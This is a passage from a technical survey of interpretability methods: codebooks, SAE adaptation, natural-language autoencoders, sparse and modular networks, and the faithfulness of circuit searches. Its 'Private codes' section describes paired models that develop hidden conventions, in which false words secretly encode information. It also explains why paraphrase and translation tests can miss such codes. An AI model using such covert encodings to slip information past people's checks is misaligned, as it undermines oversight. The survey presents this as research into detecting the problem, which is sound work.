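|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories (1 layer) | 59.3 | 57.9 | 47.1 |
| Number sequences (4 layers) | 96.8 | 96.4 | 58.5 |
| Wikipedia (24 layers) | 50.5 | 46.2 | 31.2 |

Freezing the models made a large difference, though it should have made little if the codes had only described states the models already had. Most of the success therefore came from changing the models to suit the codes. On Wikipedia, the altered model also lost substantial accuracy. With eight codes per head, the 410-million-parameter model was about as accurate as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes per head, it regained some of that accuracy, reaching 48.4 per cent.

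In return, the codes are part of the network's computation. Tamkin and colleagues studied this with number sequences generated by a machine with 100 states. Each state was written as two digits and had ten possible next states. They found codes that were active on particular states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neuron at the same recall. They also found codes for the 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it. Each layer had only 128 neurons, so the codebook had separated features that must have overlapped before.

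The models clearly use these codes. When the researchers replaced the codes for one state with those for another, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. In the language models, switching on codes associated with football raised the share of generated Wikipedia-style passages that mentioned the sport from 7.5 to 95 per cent.

The cleanest codes came from a poor version of the number model, though. It had codebooks on both the attention heads and the feedforward blocks, and each codebook passed on one code. Only 63.7 per cent of its moves were valid, compared with 96.8 per cent for the model without codes. Allowing 128 codes raised this to 95.8 per cent, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder for a person to follow than a single code.

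### Adapting a model to a finished autoencoder

With an ordinary SAE, the describer adapts to the model, and it always leaves something out. Putting its reconstruction back into the model therefore raises the prediction loss. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a finished SAE fixed and adjusted the model around it. They added a small correction to each of the model's weight matrices:

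$$Wx \;\rightarrow\; Wx + ABx$$

Training keeps *W* frozen and adjusts only *A* and *B*, two thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than *W*. The aim is to make the model with the SAE inserted give nearly the same predictions as the original model without it.

On Google's Gemma 2 models, 15 million tokens of this training removed 30 to 55 per cent of the increase in loss that the SAE had caused. The benefit was much larger when several SAEs were inserted at once, which is necessary for tracing a circuit from layer to layer. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, the training reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

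In the Gemma 2 experiments, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE. The SAE's input activations were therefore exactly the same as before and can't have become easier to describe. Instead, the later layers changed in how they responded to an incomplete description. Adapting just the next layer gave 88 per cent of the improvement from adapting all the later ones.

In another experiment they adapted every layer, including those before the SAE. The features stayed about as hard to describe in words. An automated test of how well a written description predicts when a feature is active gave 0.830 for the adapted model and 0.832 for the original. But the features became slightly more useful for some purposes. For example, the accuracy of a classifier that could use only the single best SAE feature rose from 73.2 to 76.0 per cent.

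This clearly alters the model to suit the describer, but it doesn't necessarily make the model a worse guide to the original. Inserting the SAE without adapting the model, the usual alternative, also disturbs the later layers. Chen and colleagues compared activations across 500,000 tokens and found that, with the SAE inserted, the adapted model was slightly closer to the original than the unadapted model was. They acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes, and they hadn't shown that adapted models yield more faithful circuits. A later layer that relied on a detail missing from the SAE must do without it or compute it from something else, so a circuit traced through that layer could miss the original step.

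### Leaving the model frozen

Researchers can also freeze the model and train only the parts that describe it. The reconstruction loss then shapes the descriptions but cannot remove facts from the model's states, and a correct description applies to the model people actually use.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor, built from the same model's lower layers, reads the description and tries to recover the activation. Both learn to reduce

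$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser has to be trained with reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through its choice of words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the verbaliser writes eight descriptions of each activation and gets more reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

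This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some of Anthropic's early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. The reconstructor then accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and further training raised that to between 60 and 80 per cent. The text stayed readable, although the writing got worse.

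The descriptions often contained false claims about the input text, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were right more often than details. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

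Dingeto tested a publicly released natural-language autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, in a similar way. A score, *r̃*, sets chance-level reconstruction at 0 and perfect reconstruction at 1. For each specific claim *c*, Dingeto swapped in a false or different alternative, left the rest of the description alone and measured the drop:

$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

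A claim counts as "grounded" if the drop exceeds a threshold, usually 0.05. The descriptions scored 0.84 overall, yet only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. That percentage is a lower bound because the method can miss real dependence, but the score evidently came from the general subject. Rewording the description lowered the score only to 0.75, while masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for any one statement in the text.

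In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) replace the goal of reconstruction with predicting the text that comes next. Their encoder reads activations from layer 15 of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B and picks 16 active concepts per token from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, adapted from the same language model, learns to make the prediction from those concepts alone. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about the original model, such as what it assumes about a user.

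The encoder and decoder need to learn together. When Huang and colleagues used an already trained SAE as the encoder and trained only the decoder, the decoder answered these questions poorly. But a concept that helps the decoder needn't mean much to a person. In one example, the model had been told that its user was male, and the relevant concepts were described as marking the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person could guess the connection only after knowing the answer.

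With more training data, the decoder's predictions kept improving, but the scores for how well human language could describe the concepts levelled off. Huang and colleagues call the decoder "a (very rough) proxy for the human". When they added a known concept to the model's activations, an ordinary SAE identified directly relevant features more often than their encoder did.

### Private codes

Two parts that learn together can also settle on a language of their own. Dingeto looked for this in the story models. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The verbaliser described Mia at a market with a mirror, and added that she would paint and find a shell. The reconstruction score was 0.94. Changing each word in turn gave these results:

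| Word in the description | True? | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| market | no | 0.10 |
| mirror | no | 0.11 |
| paint | no | 0.14 |
| shell | no | 0.00 |

The one true word contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction, which relied on three false ones. Dingeto calls such wording a private code. For this pair, "market" evidently signalled something about the activation unrelated to markets.

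Training allows this because the reward depends only on whether the reconstructor recovers the activation, so any consistent use of a word works. The story template also requires the verbaliser to name one of eight activities and one of eight endings. The activation can't contain either, since both come after the reading point, so the 64 combinations can carry up to six bits of other information.

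Private codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's ordinary training runs. In the affected parts of the description, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80. In the marketplace stories, one code used a fact that hadn't occurred yet.

To expose the codes, Dingeto trained another reconstructor without this verbaliser's output. It had learned the words' ordinary meanings, so it could not use a private convention. In the parts of the description that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, which rules out the explanation that the new reconstructor was simply worse. A reconstructor trained on differently phrased descriptions gave nearly the same result. No codes appeared when the story models had been trained with RECAP.

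Anthropic's researchers had looked for hidden messages too, and found little evidence of them. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. These tests would catch a code that depends on exact wording or order, but they could easily miss one like Dingeto's, because a faithful French translation would still place Mia at a market. If the reconstructor understands French, that false claim can carry the same signal.

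That gap in the tests doesn't show that the Claude descriptions contain such codes. The clearest evidence for codes comes from small models and templates that force the verbaliser to make a claim in every slot. In the released autoencoder for Qwen, specific claims mostly had no effect on the reconstruction, whether true or false, so few of them could have carried a code. Dingeto did find a similar pattern with Pythia-160M, where 48 per cent of the words in the control model's descriptions were grounded at a looser threshold of 0.02 but only 6 per cent were true. For the larger models, scoring the same descriptions with an independently trained reconstructor would test for codes more directly than rewording the descriptions.

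## Does forced sparsity simplify the computation?

A sparsity constraint limits how many of a network's parts can be active or connected, in the hope that a person can follow what remains. It doesn't involve a second model, so there is no pair of models that could develop a private code. The short note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes sparse activations, where each feature is active only occasionally, from sparse weights, where most connections are exactly zero. A network can have either without the other. For example, a neuron that is active only on legal documents may still take input from thousands of other neurons, which makes it hard to explain why the neuron is active even though it is easy to say when.

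### Making neurons compete

An early attempt at sparser activations came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that a transformer's feedforward blocks apply to their neurons. Their replacement, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a share of a fixed total that all the neurons divide between them:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

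Under SoLU, a neuron with a large input takes most of the softmax weight and suppresses the others. In a layer with four neurons, the input vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has length 0.5. A feature with its own neuron comes through almost three times as strongly as one that four neurons share, which creates pressure during training to give important features their own neurons.

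By itself, SoLU made language models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation after SoLU, which shifts a list of numbers so that their average is zero and divides them by their spread. With this addition, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons from every model, without knowing which model it came from. They read the passages that activated the neuron most strongly and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of those activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent in models with 1 to 40 layers. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, a difference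 of about five neurons.

The normalisation that restored performance also weakened the constraint. Suppose a feature sets four of a layer's eight neurons to 1 and the other four to 0. SoLU shrinks each 1 to 0.18. The normalisation then turns the four shrunken values into 1 and the four zeros into −1, the same result it would give for the original values. A feature that many neurons share can therefore reach the later layers at full strength, as long as no feature with its own neuron is active at the same time. The evaluators inspected the neurons before the normalisation, where such a feature is almost invisible.

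Elhage and colleagues looked for this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Among passages that activated the neuron only weakly, unrelated text was much more common after the normalisation than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the sorting was not blind. Still, the team suspected that many features essential to the model's performance had become harder to study than in an ordinary model. The evaluators had looked only at strong activations, so their test could not have detected such features, and the team later added a note to the paper saying it was more pessimistic about the test. The rise from 35 to 60 per cent could have occurred without the computation becoming any simpler.

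### Switching neurons off completely

More recent models set an exact limit on how many neurons can be active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on short children's stories. At each token, every feedforward block in their main model keeps its eight largest activations out of 8,192 and sets the rest to zero. Because these activations are exactly zero, a later normalisation cannot scale them back up.

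Their test of interpretability also covered more than the strongest activations. A language model described each of 100 random neurons from the passages that activated it most. The model then used each description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per block | Passages sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
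| Dense, smallest | 256 | 56.5% |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 86.6% |

Extra width made only a small difference, so most of the gain came from the limit. In return, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and fitted the loss with

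$$\mathcal{L} \approx 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

where *M* is the width as a multiple of 256 neurons and *K* is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the blocks about 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. *TopK Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that a moderate increase in size was enough to keep performance when some layers had such a limit. These are encouraging numbers, but the children's-story models had only five layers and little to represent beyond simple plots and common phrases.

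Korznikov and colleagues took one sparse block and trained a dense block with an eighth as many neurons to imitate it. The dense block did so closely, with an error of about 8 per cent of the variance. Yet a typical neuron in the dense block drew most of its activity from about 150 different sparse neurons. One dense neuron mixed body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. So two blocks can compute nearly the same function even when people can read only one of them. For this block at least, sparsity affected how the network arranged the computation more than what it computed. But the experiment started from a sparse model, and an ordinary model trained from scratch might have learned a different function.

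Many large language models already have a coarser kind of activation sparsity, which developers use mainly to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many feedforward blocks, called experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that features overlapped less in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compared experts with dense models, using probes that could read only a few neurons. Probes limited to a single neuron often identified a concept almost perfectly in an expert but struggled in dense models. Probes can't show that the model uses these concepts, but the result suggests that some of the benefit of sparsity can appear without training for readability.

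### Cutting most of the connections

Sparse activations do not reduce the number of connections in a block, but the method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* does. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to predict Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero at each training step. Most of the models had eight layers, and the sparsest kept only about 1 weight in 1,000. The optimiser still computed updates for the zeroed weights, so a removed connection could return if its update was large enough to put it back among the largest.

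The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a program. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task alone.

The search works on nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a block reads from or writes to the model's main pathway. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Every node *i* gets a switch *m*ᵢ, which is 1 if the circuit keeps the node and 0 if it doesn't. A node outside the circuit stays frozen at its average activation over the training text, $\bar{x}_i$, so that it no longer responds to the input:

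$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

The program looks for switches that minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept:

$$\min_{m} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(m) + c \sum_i m_i$$

A switch, like a count of nonzero weights, has no gradient to follow, so the program learns a continuous score for each switch and uses the gradient of a smooth curve in place of the switch's. The target was usually a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation.

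On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuits were also necessary for the task, since performance collapsed when the team froze only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so scattered zeros do little to speed them up.

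Part of the 16-fold difference may follow from the sparsity constraint itself, because the team's main measure of size is the number of edges, and a model with few nonzero weights has fewer edges between any given set of nodes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), for example, reports pruned vision transformers whose circuits contained fewer weights but more nodes than those of the original. The dense baseline may also be less entangled than it looks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary feedforward neurons describe a dense model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

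Some complexity may also move from the connections into the activations. A node in a sparse circuit can mean different things at different strengths, just as a concept neuron can carry extra information in its exact value. The OpenAI team tested this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. Many circuits still worked, though the results were noisy. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but the change generally harmed them more, so their nodes were harder to describe as simply on or off.

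### How the model closes a string

The model reads a string that opened with a single or double quotation mark and has to close it with the same kind. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Two neurons in the first feedforward block detect the opening quotation mark. One is positive on both single and double marks, so it shows where the string begins. The other is positive on double marks and negative on single ones, so its sign shows which kind of mark opened the string.

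An attention head in a later layer then carries this information to the end of the string. A head computes a "query" *q* at the current token and a "key" *k* and a "value" *v* at every earlier one. In a simplified form, its output is

$$\sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q k_t}}{\sum_s e^{q k_s}}$$

The query and keys determine the attention *a* that each token gets, and the values determine what the head copies from it. In this head, the key comes from the neuron that detects quotation marks, and the value comes from the neuron that distinguishes single marks from double ones. If *qk* is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at 49 other tokens, the opening mark gets 98 per cent of the attention, and the output is almost exactly its value. A positive output leads to a double closing mark and a negative output to a single one.

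In this account the query is always the same, because the head attends to a mark wherever it is. The team tested this by holding the query constant across all the training text. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero, so the simplification is good but not perfect. The circuit's main components also have 41 edges to the rest of the network. This task uses nine of them, and the others presumably serve different purposes.

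The researchers studied only three circuits by hand in this way, and they chose them because they looked simple. Another of the three tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. This average shrinks as a list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly. It did, even with no nodes removed, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a low task loss, because the researchers tested the prediction on inputs and a version of the model that the search hadn't used.

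### Circuits for a nonsense task

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The models had to choose between "he" and "she" to match a name, between "him" and "her" in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and between a full stop and a question mark at the end of a sentence.

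The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, not edges, so the reduction in circuit size can't come merely from having fewer weights between the same nodes. The comparison is rough, however, because the models had different numbers of nonzero weights.

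Drori then checked whether the circuits were faithful, meaning they described what the full model does. In one test, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The nonsense task needed a bigger circuit than the real pronoun task, which took about ten nodes, but 30 is still very few.

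Some circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the full model. For example, one attention head in the full model attended mainly to the name. The circuit kept that head but dropped its queries and keys, so the head attended equally to all *n* tokens in the text, making every *a* in the formula above 1/*n*. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were large for names and close to zero for other tokens, so the head's output was approximately the name's value divided by *n*. The circuit therefore doesn't show that the full model uses attention to pick out the name.

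Other nodes changed meaning. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. Another node was negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the full model.

In the most practical test, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, then tried the circuits on sentences in which the genders matched. When the genders differ, a circuit can succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When they match, the two rules give different answers. For "when leo went to the shop, samuel urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun in 81 per cent of the same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied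 on the second rule. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so a person relying on one of them would have predicted the wrong pronoun where the model usually gives the right one.

### Why the search misleads, and how to fix it

A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ possible circuits of 30 nodes, and the search keeps whichever does well on the task. Removing nodes can also create behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Suppose three nodes affect the score for "she". Node A adds 2, node B adds 6 and node C subtracts 6. The full model's score is 2, effectively all from A, because B and C cancel. A search can keep B alone and get a higher score of 6, but the resulting circuit then relies on a node whose effect is cancelled in the full model.

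Normalisation also contributes. Removing nodes makes the final state smaller, and the last normalisation scales it back up, so a few nodes with a weak effect can determine the answer. When Drori held the scaling factors at their full-model values, the circuits became much larger. Those circuits did better on same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another, so this change doesn't reliably solve the problem on its own.

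These failures arise when the search selects which nodes to remove, after training has fixed the model's weights, so they don't count against sparse training itself. Drori makes the same distinction. But the failures weaken the evidence for sparse training, since the 16-fold figure comes from this kind of search. A sparse model might have smaller faithful circuits, or it might just have more small subsets of nodes that can perform a task without working the way the full model does.

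Drori's procedure also differed from OpenAI's by setting removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but would have required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The OpenAI team had already acknowledged that its own circuits fell short of a much stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that a supposedly irrelevant node be able to take any value it has on ordinary text, not just its average, without harming the result.

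A reply to Drori's post proposed a different remedy. Instead of removing every node outside the circuit at once, the program would remove random subsets of them, or let an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. If *S* is the circuit and *A* is the set of nodes the adversary removes, the search becomes

$$\min_{S} \; \max_{A \,\subseteq\, \text{nodes outside } S} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\text{model without } A) + c\,|S|$$

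In the example with three nodes, an adversary testing the circuit made up of B alone can remove A and leave C in place. The score for "she" then drops to zero, which exposes the circuit as unfaithful. An unrestricted adversary could also break faithful circuits by exploiting random noise on particular inputs, so the commenter suggested making it choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of texts. The commenter added that this would also remove the need to hold the normalisation fixed.

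A better search for circuits may still leave several acceptable answers, so whether two models appear to share a circuit can depend on small details of the comparison. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to predict the next step of short formal proofs, then tested whether a dense model and one with 75 per cent of its weights at zero used the same circuit. The two models' ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped heavily when Sheng and Fu broke ties in score by a fixed rule. But many heads were tied, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was low throughout and sometimes close to chance.

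The problem can also arise with cross-layer transcoders, a popular tool for tracing circuits in trained dense models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that they can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produces the same behaviour.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set a single nonzero weight to zero, left the rest of the model intact, and recorded where in a large sample of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then used those places to write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, each in the form of a small computer program. One rule, for a weight in OpenAI's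 sparse code model, was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

To test a rule *f*, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and checked how much of the damage this undid:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

CE₀ is the intact model's prediction loss, CE<sub>∅</sub> is the loss without the weight, and CE<sub>f</sub> is the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies. A second test keeps the weight only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has a recovery close to 100 per cent in the first test and close to 0 in the second. The rule for "import" and "from" scored 100 per cent in the first and 0 in the second. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 75 per cent in the first test and at most 25 per cent in the second, and applied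 to no more than half of all tokens. The last condition excludes rules so broad that they would recover almost anything.

The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed on text the rule-writer hadn't used. For the last column, a weight had to pass reliably across ten separate samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
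| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the most informative comparison because both learned from the same stories. The sparse model had about six times the share of reliably interpretable weights. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points but did not change the models' ranking.

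Part of the gap may come from measurement. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one of them barely changes the loss, and the scores become noisy. In Pythia, about half of the variation in scores between weights came from the choice of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects on the loss. But the sparse models did best among weights with large effects, and the dense models had very few of those to compare.

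The rules can reveal distinctions that aren't visible in a neuron's activation. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights matter for different kinds, such as numbers with one, two or three digits. The scores depend heavily on what the rules can express. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best score was −0.98 when a rule could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when rules could look back eight tokens. Some of the unexplained weights may also need rules that these short programs can't express.

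This study addresses part of Drori's worry. It removes one weight at a time, so it can't assemble a new mechanism by deleting whatever interferes. It also tests the rules across the model's ordinary text instead of on one hand-made task. Since Drori's sparse model did much better than the dense one, sparse training evidently changes something in the network independently of the search for circuits.

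The study doesn't show that any particular circuit is faithful. A rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes or how it combines with others, and removing weights one at a time can miss those the network has a backup for. Even in the better of the two sparse models, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the zeros need no explanation, so most of a sparse model's parameters are easy to account for. But the nonzero weights do all the computation, and the 16-fold comparison was meant to measure whether they form simpler mechanisms than a dense model's. The way to find out, as Drori suggests, is to repeat that comparison with a search that rewards faithfulness as well as small size.

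## Do modularity penalties separate functions or only weights?

A sparsity constraint limits how many connections a network has, wherever they are. A modularity penalty encourages the strong connections to stay inside groups of neurons, so that a person could study one group at a time. This helps only if structural and functional modularity go together. A network is structurally modular if its weights are strong within groups of neurons and weak between them, and functionally modular if different groups do different jobs. The penalties act on weights, so they directly reward only structural modularity. It therefore makes sense to measure the two separately, as Casper, Hod and colleagues do in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*.

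### Measuring how far the weights separate

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the absolute value of the weight between two neurons is the strength of the link between them. An algorithm divides the neurons into *k* groups, and the normalised cut measures how well the division works:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

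*W* is the total strength of the links that leave group *X*ᵢ. The volume adds up the link strengths of every neuron in the group, so it counts each internal link twice, once from each end. Each term is therefore the share of a group's link strength that leaves the group, and an n-cut of zero means that no links run between the groups.

In a small example, two lower neurons, *a* and *b*, feed two upper neurons, *c* and *d*. The weights from *a* to *c* and from *b* to *d* are 3, and the other two are 1. Each neuron's links have a total strength of 4, so the groups {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} each have a volume of 8. The links between the groups have a total strength of 2, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. If all four weights were 2, the n-cut would be 4/8 + 4/8 = 1.

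Uneven weights can form groups by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffle the weights within each layer and cluster the shuffled copies. The weights in the example have six possible arrangements. The lowest n-cut is 0.5 for two of them and 1.07 for the other four, which averages 0.88. The original network's n-cut is 0.38 below that average, so it is more modular than the average shuffle.

Ordinary networks don't divide cleanly into groups of neurons. An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), divided small digit classifiers into four groups after removing 90 per cent of their weights. The average n-cut, which is lower when groups are more separate, was 2.00, compared with 2.04 for shuffled copies and 2.3 to 2.45 for untrained networks. An n-cut of 2.00 across four groups means that about half of a typical group's connection strength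 goes to other groups.

The n-cut also doesn't depend on activations. If *a* and *b* always carry the same signal, the two groups in the example do the same job, but the n-cut is still 0.5. To measure function, researchers have to look at what the neurons respond to or what they affect. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, grouped neurons by similarity in both ways. Methods based on upstream information mostly produced similar groups, as did methods based on downstream information, but the upstream groups were quite different from the downstream ones.

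### Adding modularity to the loss

Training can't easily minimise the n-cut directly, because assigning neurons to groups is a discrete choice. Filan and colleagues instead penalised eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix computed from the weights. If a graph has *k* disconnected pieces, its *k* smallest eigenvalues are zero, and a small *k*-th eigenvalue guarantees that some division into *k* groups has a low cut. They trained ten small digit classifiers with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, and ten others without it. The penalised networks were more modular, in absolute terms and relative to shuffled versions of themselves, and lost little accuracy.

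Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, chose the groups before training. They simply cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

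With four groups, random weights score about 0.25. Pythia-70M started at 0.24 and reached 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data. The groups were arbitrary, so the 0.97 can't mean that the method found divisions already present in the model.

Golechha and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, then tested what the groups did. They ran the network with only one group switched on to test whether that group was sufficient for recognising a class, and then with only that group switched off to test whether it was necessary. One group could recognise ships almost on its own, and another was both sufficient and necessary for trucks.

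The first version of the paper presented this as specialisation. A revised version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, includes the same test on a network trained without the modularity penalty. That network's groups also specialised by class, so the specialisation can't be attributed to the penalty.

The modularity penalty did shrink the circuits. For the same photographs, circuits in the ordinary network contained on average 61 per cent more weights than those in the modular one. But the penalty had already pushed the weights between groups toward zero, so this count has the same weakness as the edge counts for weight-sparse language models.

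In language models, the evidence for separate functions is even weaker. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small with four groups in its feedforward blocks, and tested each group alone on examples that the full model got right. They report in the main text that most examples needed only one or two groups in the modular model, while many needed three or four in the ordinary one. In the appendix, however, they explain that the plotted number is how many groups failed when tested alone, so a value of one means that any of the other three was enough. On this reading, the penalty produced groups that could substitute for one another, which is nearly the opposite of separating their functions.

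The same researchers also trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. It solved the task with every component completely divided into groups. The wave patterns in its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its inputs) closely resembled those earlier researchers found in ordinary networks, and Golechha and colleagues conclude that it had learned the same algorithm. The penalty seems to have rearranged the weights in this case without changing the algorithm.

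### Charging for the length of a connection

Brains keep many of their connections short, because long ones take up energy and space. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imitate this by giving each neuron a position and charging for every connection in proportion to its length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}|, \qquad d_{jk} = A\,|x_j - x_k| + y_*$$

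Here *x* is a neuron's position along its layer, *y*<sub>*</sub> is the distance between layers, and the sum runs over all connections. (The full loss also penalizes biases.) When *A* is zero, this is an ordinary sparsity penalty, but a larger *A* penalizes a distant connection more than a nearby one of the same strength.

Gradient descent often leaves neurons far from the neurons they connect to, so every few hundred steps the program also swaps neurons within a layer if that shortens the wiring. Each neuron keeps all its connections when it moves, so a swap doesn't change the network's output or its n-cut, but it can make a diagram of the network much easier to read.

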